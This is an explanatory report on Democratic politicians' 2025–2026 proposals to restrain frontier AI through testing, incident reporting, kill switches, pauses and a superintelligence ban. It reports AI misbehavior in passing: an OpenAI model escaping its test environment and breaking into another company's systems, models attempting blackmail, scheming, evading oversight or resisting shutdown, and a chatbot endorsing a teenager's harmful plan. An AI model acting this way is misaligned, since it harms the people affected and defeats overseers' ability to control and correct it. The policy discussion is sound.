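# Democratic politicians' calls for AI safeguards, kill switches and pauses, and the party's divisions over them, 2025–2026

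## The politicians, the party's wings and the technology at issue

In 2025 and 2026, Democratic politicians in the United States proposed several ways to restrain the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The mildest proposals would require companies to test their systems and report accidents. Others would let the government order a shutdown, halt data center construction, or temporarily stop the development of stronger systems. The most far-reaching would outlaw AI that surpasses human intelligence. Democrats disagreed about how far to go. Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress throughout, and Congress had passed none of these proposals when voters gave Democrats the House and the Senate in November 2026.

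### Frontier models and what it takes to build them

Most of the proposals concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer or a command to another program). During training, the model predicts the next word in a passage, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats across trillions of words. Later rounds of training reward correct solutions and obedience to instructions. Developers therefore shape a model's behavior without specifying it directly, and they find out much of what it can do only by trying it, which is the main reason so many bills begin with testing.

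A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually use something they can measure, such as the cost of training, the computing power used in training, or the developer's revenue. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 covers models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

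A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, while 25,000 of them working together would need a little under four months. Few companies can buy, house and power that many chips, so a law with this threshold applies to only a few. Because chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a fixed number of operations will eventually cover models that nobody considers frontier and miss some that are.

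Once a model is trained, copies of it run on chips in data centers and answer users' requests. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does, but requests arrive continuously. Training and running a model use the same kinds of chips, buildings and power lines.

By 2026 much of the worry in Congress was about agents, models that "don't just answer questions but go out into the world and act" (Lieu, 2026, *AI is already too powerful*). Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a computer science degree, had an agent pitch an op-ed to the Los Angeles Times. He opened a new email account for this because he could not predict what the agent would do with his real one.

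### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. A system that outperforms every human only in a narrow area, such as chess or proving theorems, does not qualify.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system, whatever its general intelligence, that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. News coverage tended to narrow this definition. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026), an early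 report for POLITICO, described abilities that "far surpass humans", a much higher bar than matching them. President Donald Trump used the word even more loosely when he told the United Nations in September 2026 that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence".

Loss of control, which does not require superintelligence, is a situation in which an AI system pursues goals its developer or operator did not intend and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. Lieu illustrates the first half of this definition with an example. If he sends his son to buy milk with $4 and the price has risen to $5, the boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank for the extra dollar. An AI agent that works single-mindedly toward its goal may lack that common sense. The second half distinguishes loss of control from a malfunction that the operator notices and ends within a minute by switching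 the agent off. Control is lost if the switch fails or nobody notices in time.

### The two wings and their caucuses

Neither wing of the Democratic Party is formally defined. The closest things to membership lists are the rosters of congressional caucuses, voluntary groups that lawmakers join to coordinate on policy and bargain with party leaders.

The progressive wing favors stronger public control of large companies, and many of its members belong to the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Greg Casar, a congressman from Austin, Texas, has chaired the caucus since January 3, 2025. When he was elected chair in December 2024, he promised that the caucus would make the party stand up to corporate interests, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Greg Casar Elected as Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair* (2024). He applied that argument to AI, urging Democrats to become "AI populists"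 on the side of working people. The caucus will have more than 100 members in the Congress that opens in January 2027, and as chair, Casar has a weekly meeting with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026).

The moderate wing puts more weight on innovation, support for business and agreements with Republicans. Its main group in the House is the New Democrat Coalition, which Roll Call's *‘Be that bridge’* (2025) calls a "moderate, pro-business caucus". Brad Schneider of Illinois led it in 2025 and 2026, and Nikki Budzinski, also of Illinois, takes over in 2027. The coalition's governing agenda for 2026, *New Dems’ American Promise*, calls for harnessing AI's potential with guardrails for workers and consumers, and for making data centers pay for their own energy.

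The moderates are the larger group and already made up more than half of House Democrats in early 2025. The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026) puts their number after the election at 142, out of 260 House Democrats. A bill needs 218 votes to pass when every member votes, so neither caucus can pass one alone.

Caucus membership is only a rough guide to a politician's views, partly because the two caucuses overlap. Jennifer McClellan of Virginia appears in the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Caucus Members* and among the leaders listed in the New Democrat Coalition's *Year in Review 2025* (2025). Lieu calls himself a progressive, but he wrote his kill switch bill with a conservative Republican and did not make it a ban.

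Bernie Sanders of Vermont did more than anyone else in Congress to put AI pauses and bans on the agenda. He is formally an independent, but he has caucused with the Democrats since entering the Senate in 2007, so he counts toward their total when the chamber works out who has the majority, and he gets his committee seats through them. He has twice sought the party's presidential nomination and is the only senator in the Progressive Caucus, whose chair is his partner on the superintelligence bill. This report includes him because he represents the left end of the Democratic debate.

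### Four kinds of measure

Safeguards are conditions on building, releasing or using AI. A company might have to test a model before release, let outside examiners inspect it, report serious incidents or block certain uses. A company that meets the conditions may go on to build more powerful models.

A kill switch stops a system that is already running but does not prevent the developer from training its next model. The term covers both a developer's technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model and a government's power to order it. Everyday usage often leaves out the government power. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, defines a kill switch as a mechanism, such as an emergency shutdown or a control that cuts off a model's internet access. Most of the political difficulty lies in the order, since somebody has to hold the power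 to give it.

A pause temporarily stops new work and leaves existing models in service. A data center pause halts the building or expansion of facilities that train and run AI, regardless of who uses them, but a company could still train a stronger model on the chips it has. A development pause halts the creation of more capable models, even in existing facilities, until stated conditions are met, but a company could still build data centers in the meantime.

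A ban stops the work permanently. The proposed ban applies only to superintelligence, and only a repeal by Congress would lift it, not a test result or a new agency.

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a ban, a pause and a strict safeguard, so headlines that called it "the ban" or "the pause" each described only part of it. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

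### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

In 2025, Democrats mainly issued warnings, introduced bills on AI testing and took part in the fight over state laws. A call for a data center pause came at the end of that year, and a bill followed in spring 2026. The kill switch bill, the call for a development pause and the superintelligence ban also came in 2026, the last two only in the two months before the election.

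- January 2025: Republicans take control of the whole federal government. They had won the Senate and kept the House in the 2024 election, and Trump returns to the White House on January 20.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. In the same month moderate House Democrats publish an AI strategy built around middle-class workers.
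- Mid-September 2025: Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposes a fund, paid for by technology companies, to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI. Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* finds the party settling on a message about jobs and inequality, with few details behind it. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says he wants to revive the effort against state laws.
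- September 29, 2025: Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of the most advanced models.
- December 2025: Sanders calls for a national pause on building data centers, the first member of Congress to do so. A bill follows in March 2026.
- January 8, 2026: Eleven advocacy groups write to Jeffries to complain that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI policy are too close to the industry. The co-chairs are Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a party torn between a populist message and a more innovation-friendly one.
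- June 12, 2026: The Commerce Department issues an export control directive that leads to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cybersecurity incidents. Lieu later cites the episode as proof that the government had to improvise.
- July 23, 2026: Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, shortly after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to that incident and to the Commerce Department's June action.
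- September 3, 2026: Sanders and Casar call for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on the development of advanced models, and say they are preparing a bill.
- September 23, 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil the bill. Two Democratic governors whom the press counts as possible presidential candidates have just acted too: Gavin Newsom of California signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI on September 22. Also in September, the Senate blocks a shutdown bill from a Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana.
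- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress. They flip seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, by the count in Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, and will hold the House by 260 to 175. The new Congress opens in January 2027, with Trump still in the White House.

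## The dangers Democrats described

Democrats who wanted to restrain AI feared different things. Some expected it to destroy jobs faster than the economy could replace them. Others objected to the power it would give a few companies, or worried about teenagers confiding in chatbots. A smaller group warned in 2025 that people could lose control of AI or use it to cause mass casualties, and by late 2026 that warning had become the most prominent. Politicians often combined several of these concerns in one speech, although each rests on different assumptions and supports different laws.

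### Mass job loss

In 2025, Democrats warned mainly about job losses. They assumed that AI would soon do much of what people do for a living, that employers would use it to replace workers rather than make them more productive, and that new jobs would come too slowly for the people who lost theirs.

At a summit in Washington that September, Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from Silicon Valley, argued that workers should share in the profits if AI raises their productivity. Kelly said at the same event that nobody would benefit if 10 million people lost their jobs to AI and had no good alternative, Axios reported.

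Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut sounded more alarmed. At the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on September 29, 2025, he warned that advanced AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Murphy Addresses AI's Potential Impact on Jobs and Social Connection* (2025), a machine-written summary of his press release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the same estimate in May. Murphy also told Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, that the issue would be good politics for whichever party took the threat to jobs more seriously.

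On September 17, 2025, Sen. Mark Kelly proposed the AI Horizon Fund, a federal fund paid for by the AI industry, in a roadmap called *AI for America*. The fund would support union apprenticeships, community college courses, and energy and water infrastructure, and Congress would not have to approve the spending each year. Kelly also wanted more generous unemployment insurance for displaced workers, and he conceded that earlier programs for people who lost jobs to foreign trade had too often failed them. He left open how to charge the companies. The options included basing payments on their use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-powered advertising, or on windfall revenue. He had no immediate plans to turn any of this into a bill.

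Kelly's roadmap mentioned a possible 12 million "job transitions" by 2030, a figure that includes people moving from shrinking fields to growing ones. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), released on October 6 by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million US jobs within ten years. Sanders, the senior member on the committee's Democratic side, had told the staff to study what they called "artificial labor".

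The staff started with a federal catalog that had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, 15,638 tasks in all. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether AI and machines could, within ten years, automate each task fully, partially, with a human in the loop, or not at all. They then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people who held the job in 2023 and added up the results. The percentage was 89% for fast food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers. About 3.7 million people were fast food and counter workers, so the staff counted 3.3 million of those jobs as replaced.

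The step from tasks to jobs is the weakest part of the estimate. Pethokoukis (2025), a commentator who favors rapid technological progress, objected that the staff had treated a chatbot's answers about tasks as evidence that people would lose their jobs. For example, the staff put registered nurses at 40%, or 1.3 million jobs. But if software took over 40% of a nurse's duties, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, or it might keep them all and give patients more attention, and task ratings cannot predict which it would do.

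The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-technology think tank, was harsher. Its *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) compared the exercise to a well-known forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that put 47% of jobs at risk. By ITIF's account, insurance underwriting, which they ranked as the most exposed occupation, grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021, while recreational therapy, which they ranked as the safest, shrank by 8.9%. ITIF also claimed that the Senate staff had assumed less complex tasks were easier to automate, but by the staff's own description, the model rated every task. The comparison with Frey and Osborne still counts against the 97 million figure, because both forecasts infer future employment from what a machine might be able to do.

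Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared the figure of 100 million jobs with normal turnover. In *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025), he estimated that 4 to 6 million US jobs end in an ordinary month, or 480 to 720 million in a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of normal turnover or less. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because a store usually replaces a cashier who quits, whereas the Senate staff were counting work that people would no longer do. Rinehart makes a stronger case when he notes that the staff said little about what automation costs a company, and that small changes in method had produced earlier estimates of job loss ranging from 9% to 47%.

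The dispute over method reflects an older argument about whether automation causes lasting unemployment at all. ITIF accused the staff of the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to go around. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers spend the savings elsewhere and employers hire people there. The staff argued that a factory worker cannot retrain as a programmer if AI takes the programming job too. History favors ITIF, but past machines left plenty of work that only people could do. If AI eventually does the new jobs as well as the old ones, that history won't be much help in predicting what happens. The staff wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their figure one potential future.

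### Power in the hands of a few companies

Sen. Bernie Sanders was at least as concerned about who would own AI. In *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, from his office, he blamed "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades". His staff calculated that the eight richest Americans, all heads or major shareholders of technology companies, together held more wealth than the bottom 59% of the country. On this account, AI could do harm even if it worked exactly as intended, because a few companies control the technology, and their owners will keep most of the gains and use the money to make government serve their interests.

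The remedies follow from that diagnosis, and most would change companies rather than AI models. The staff wanted large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock and let them elect at least 45% of the board. They also proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations that automate, and much stronger unions. These measures would not have paused AI development.

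Murphy emphasized political power. In a 2025 speech in Paris, he called the Trump administration "fully captured by the AI industry", according to *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*, from Sen. Chris Murphy's office. He complained that Vice President JD Vance had promised a safe internet without endorsing any rule to achieve it.

ITIF replied that competition forces companies to pass their savings on as lower prices or higher wages. It also found a flaw in the staff's main chart, which compared the growth of total corporate profits since 1973 with that of the average worker's wages. The comparison is misleading because totals, unlike averages, grow with the size of the economy. ITIF's alternative, a 649% rise in total wages, has a related flaw, since it starts in 1982 and partly reflects a bigger workforce. ITIF's argument about competition is harder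 to judge, because it may hold for supermarkets or trucking, but Sanders's complaint is that the companies supplying the AI face too little competition.

Rinehart raised a practical objection to the robot tax, pointing out that the small industrial computers that control production lines come in manual and automated versions, and that factories often use them alongside human operators. A law would have to specify which of these machines count as robots, and taxing the wrong ones could push manufacturers toward worse equipment without saving any jobs.

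### Harm to relationships and children

Murphy also discussed loneliness in his speeches. In Paris, he said he feared young people would become more isolated as "robot friends replace real friends". The Brookings Institution had organized the September event around meaning and fulfillment, including how AI changes people's sense of worth at work and how they form relationships. The worry is that an always available, agreeable chatbot can crowd out human company, and that children are the least able to notice when this happens or when its advice is dangerous.

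In June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, described an exchange in which a teenager told a therapy chatbot that he needed to get rid of his parents so that he and the AI could be together. The chatbot replied that this sounded perfect. He praised a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed to ban therapy chatbots. Kelly's roadmap also listed risks to teenagers' mental health, citing news reports about a suicidal boy who confided in ChatGPT and about Meta rules that had let chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children.

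These cases show that the harm occurs, and with products already on sale, but they give little indication of how common it is or whether chatbots leave most users lonelier. The CHRO Association, a group for corporate personnel chiefs, reported that Republicans at a Senate hearing in October 2025 shared the concern about minors and chatbots and disagreed mainly about how to regulate. The main argument against a broad ban is that it would also take away uses that help people. Krishnamoorthi, perhaps unintentionally, supported that argument by opening the same speech with the story of a woman paralyzed by a stroke who could speak again thanks to AI and a brain implant. A narrower rule about what a chatbot may do with a minor would avoid most of that loss without requiring anyone to stop building stronger models.

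### Loss of control and mass-casualty misuse

Democrats tended to describe two dangers together, loss of control and misuse. Loss of control can happen even if everyone involved means well. In misuse, the system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do harm, such as making a virus or bringing down a power grid. Both warnings assume that models are becoming capable of catastrophic damage. The warning about loss of control also assumes that methods for controlling models are falling behind, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down on its own.

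Some Democrats were already talking this way in 2025. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a June 25 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has several examples. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the committee, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have broken free. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be aligned with human values and comply with the laws that apply to people. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He added that neither American nor Chinese AI should come out "until we know it is safe".

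Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so the witnesses were to answer in writing.

Other Democrats at the hearing drew different conclusions from similar premises. Ritchie Torres of New York predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would become the superpower of the century, and wanted the United States to pursue it "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, who worried about autonomous weapons, wanted an international agreement modeled on the Geneva Conventions. Khanna asked whether certain high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification, then turned to unemployment among young graduates.

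Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist who testified, feared that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong while China pressed ahead. He suspected that China was having no comparable debate. Murphy disputed this in Paris, arguing that China did regulate AI, though more lightly than the European Union, and would be glad to see Americans serve as guinea pigs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the committee that safety was part of winning, because a company would not want its next model designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. That is a good argument for testing, but it gives less support to halting development, since a country that halts can fall behind even if its models become safer.

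Critics on the left also complained that talk of an AI revolution distracts from damage already under way. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, published an essay in 2026 that accused Sanders of repeating the industry's hype in his jobs report while lawmakers missed a growing financial bubble. The same criticism applies even more to warnings about superintelligence, which make the companies' products sound more powerful still. Congress also has limited time, so work on rogue AI leaves less for issues such as teenagers' use of chatbots.

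Tokuda had offered the best reply a year earlier. She said today's models already invent facts, show bias and behave unpredictably, and are probably the simplest anyone will ever have to manage. If developers cannot make these models reliable, that is a reason to worry about the next ones. Her reply addresses harms from unreliable models, but not the concerns of someone worried mainly about a stock market bubble or the ownership of AI companies.

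### How the emphasis changed in 2026

In a March 2026 speech at Brookings, Kelly returned to his roadmap and said he wanted to avoid repeating Congress's failures on social media (Urbach, 2026). Several incidents followed that summer, including an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment, and people inside the industry issued public warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who felt unable to slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

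On November 24, three weeks after the election, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates had described doubts about whether future frontier models could ever be safe to release. Researchers had not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

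Mills (2026) reports in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that four senators had responded by November 25. Kelly compared AI to nuclear weapons and said, "We need safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now." Brian Schatz of Hawaii said the risks were imminent and called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the following year. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said that Congress had to act. Sanders said that the people creating AI feared it could soon escape their control, and told Congress to "pause advanced AI development NOW".

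Four senators reacting to one news story do not represent the whole party, and the sources' worries, however well informed, do not establish how likely a disaster is. The suspicion of industry hype is also worth considering, though it is hard to reconcile with employees wanting their own companies to stop training models. Since 2025, the issue had become more prominent and the people raising it had changed. Kelly had already asked for rigorous testing before release in his roadmap, but safety came in its fourth chapter, after the fund, the workers and the data centers, whereas now it was his whole message. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland told Axios that voters hate AI because they fear losing control.

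### Whether the danger decides the remedy

A belief that AI will destroy jobs is compatible with almost any policy. Kelly wanted AI companies to pay for retraining workers. Sanders wanted to shorten the working week and tax automation, but he did not call for a halt to development in October 2025, even though his staff had just estimated that AI might replace 97 million jobs. A pause or a high enough tax would delay the losses, but neither would support workers who lost their jobs. The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *Democrats pivot on AI*, welcomed Kelly's plan as a turn from regulating AI models toward redistributing the proceeds. That describes the fund in his plan well but understates his interest in testing.

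People warned about AI that could build its own successors for different reasons. Sanders's staff were concerned about jobs, warning that software engineers were creating their own replacements, which could then create replacements of their own. They also quoted Meta's claim that superintelligence was "now in sight" in a table listing companies' layoffs and executive pay. At the House hearing, the witness Mark Beall, who represents an AI policy group, called an AI system that can build its successors the "very clear red line" where the danger starts.

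Loss of control leaves fewer remedies, because the danger can arise before a product is released. Retraining would not help, and a rule that applies only at release would come too late if a model escaped during testing. A company can reduce misuse by limiting who may use a model and what the model will help with, as long as nobody steals the model.

Even so, a politician can fear losing control of AI without supporting a pause. Kelly and Sanders responded to the same reporting in the same week, but only Sanders asked for development to stop. Kelly's examiners make sense if they can spot a dangerous model in time and the developer can fix it. If nobody knows how to fix it, examiners can still warn of the danger, but someone needs the authority to stop the work.

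## Safeguards: testing, incident reports and limits on use

Between September 2025 and December 2026, Democrats backed at least seven federal bills or drafts that would place safeguards on AI while letting development continue. Republicans also backed several of them, and Democratic governors signed laws in California and New York. The measures differ most in what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

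### Federal testing before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Blumenthal and Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025, would make testing by the Department of Energy compulsory. The department is a reasonable choice because it runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers and has long experience with national security research. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to open a testing program, and any developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to take part. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different threshold, but only a joint resolution of Congress could put it into effect.

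Developers would have to hand over a model's weights, code, training data and architecture details on request. Officials would then test for "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming behavior" (a model hiding its real goals) and serious erosion of civil liberties or competition. Much of the work would be red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) they expected from outsiders.

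A developer that stayed out of the program, or deployed a covered model without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day. That is at least $365 million a year, or about 7% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion. LegisLetter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, gives the same daily minimum. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download would count as deployment, which matters because nobody can recall those copies after a bad test result.

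The bill would ban deployment only if the developer had not complied with the program, so a model could do badly on every test and still go on sale. The department would send the developer a formal risk report and work on ways to contain the dangers it found.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would collect test results first and leave decisions about how to use them until later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the results, with proposals for standards, certification, licensing and continuous monitoring of the hardware that companies use. If the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to develop options that could include nationalization. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

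In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, presented a wider agenda, the "Framework for America's AI Future". He introduced six bills the same day, on subjects including data center disclosure, doctoral training and AI security, and proposed a fund to retrain workers. "We're not putting this genie back in the bottle," he told the Senate, according to his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*. He said he aimed to guide innovation rather than slow it.

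Warner's Secure AI Development Act would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking. Developers would have to give the NSA access at least 21 calendar days in advance, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that this access includes the weights, that developers would have to register their frontier models, and that the minimum fine is $100,000 for each day a model is available in violation. That is less than 1% of revenue for the same $5 billion company.

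Three weeks may be enough for the NSA to find out whether a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, but it leaves little time to fix anything. Both bills also create a new risk, because a foreign intelligence service could steal the extra copy of the weights kept in a government building.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, added her own principles in October 2026, which also gave the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

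### The line between a test and a license

Mandatory testing becomes licensing when a company needs official approval to release a model. On their face, neither of the two testing bills requires such approval. A developer would have to cooperate with the Department of Energy under one bill and give the NSA its 21 days under the other.

The 2025 bill could still work like a license in practice, depending on what counts as complying. If a company only has to answer the department's requests for data, it can release its model while testing continues, but if it has to wait for the tests to finish, the department can block the model by being slow. Biometric Update calls the arrangement "pre-market approvals", which fits the stricter reading.

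Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require a license before an advanced model could be released, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A House draft from the same week, the SAFE AI Act, would instead set safety standards and let the Secretary of Commerce block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

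A licensing law and a veto power would differ most clearly at an understaffed agency. Under a licensing law, finished models would wait in a backlog, whereas if officials had only a veto, some would be released before anyone had reviewed them properly. A politician who mainly fears catastrophe should therefore prefer licensing, while one who fears that officials will favor their friends has reason to prefer the veto. Hashim, Irwin and Ford add that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. If so, companies in late 2026 already faced something like a licensing requirement, with no statute setting out the grounds for refusal.

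### Published safety plans in California and New York

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their model weights from theft. The law does not involve government testing. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer above the revenue threshold, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

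A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that New York's law has the same single-incident condition. A model that helped thousands of separate swindlers steal small sums totaling more than $1 billion would probably not meet the definition.

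The larger gap is that each company writes its own plan, so a company that promised little and kept its promise would comply. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organizations objected to this approach in a letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The lighter approach still has some merit, because a published plan gives employees, journalists and prosecutors something to hold the company to, and a legislature can require one before anybody agrees on the right standard.

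Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before Newsom signed it by removing the yearly outside audits that a July 2025 version would have required from 2030. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, had also included outside audits, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a state assembly committee document.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The deal kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an office in the state's Department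 of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A year after signing a bill without the audits, Newsom moved back toward outside review with a September 2026 executive order meant to speed up a state law on independent oversight.

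### Incident reports

When Blumenthal and Hawley presented their bill, Daniel Ho of Stanford University argued that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough." Ho wanted developers to also report what goes wrong after release, much as drug companies report side effects. The 2025 bill has no standing system for such reports, but later measures do, with very different deadlines.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | When a report is due |
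|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in the House | 7 days, sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Since revised | 72 hours |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Bill in the Senate | Voluntary |

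The AI Incident Reporting Act is the most detailed federal bill on this subject. Its sponsor is Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who also worked with Lieu on the kill switch bill. Two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined him in August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the bill covers. Those developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of its weights, and abilities that could seriously help someone attack infrastructure or build weapons of mass destruction.

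The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers near misses. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave a user workable instructions for a biological weapon, even if the user had no intention of following them, because luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm.

The bill exempts misbehavior that a test was designed to provoke, but only if the model is not in production use and the behavior does not indicate what it would do there. A developer would almost certainly have to report an escape like that of the OpenAI model in July 2026, which ended in another company's systems. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a model that attempts blackmail in a staged scenario. The developer would make the first judgment about whether the behavior indicates what the model would do in production, and it has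 an obvious interest in deciding that it doesn't.

The clause on AI that speeds up AI research covers models that show this ability "when unprompted". Read literally, it might not require a report from a company that tells its model to design the next one, because the company has prompted the model. Yet this is the situation that most worries people who fear AI building its own successors.

Moran's bill would protect developers in return for reporting incidents. The reports would be exempt from public records laws. Nobody could use them as evidence against the company that filed them, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a danger, and a court could still hold the company liable using evidence from elsewhere. Failing to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

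This bargain makes sense if the main problem is that companies hide their mistakes, but less so if the public needs to know about them. If a report described imminent or ongoing serious harm, the Secretary would have 48 hours to inform the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees, but not the committees' senior minority members.

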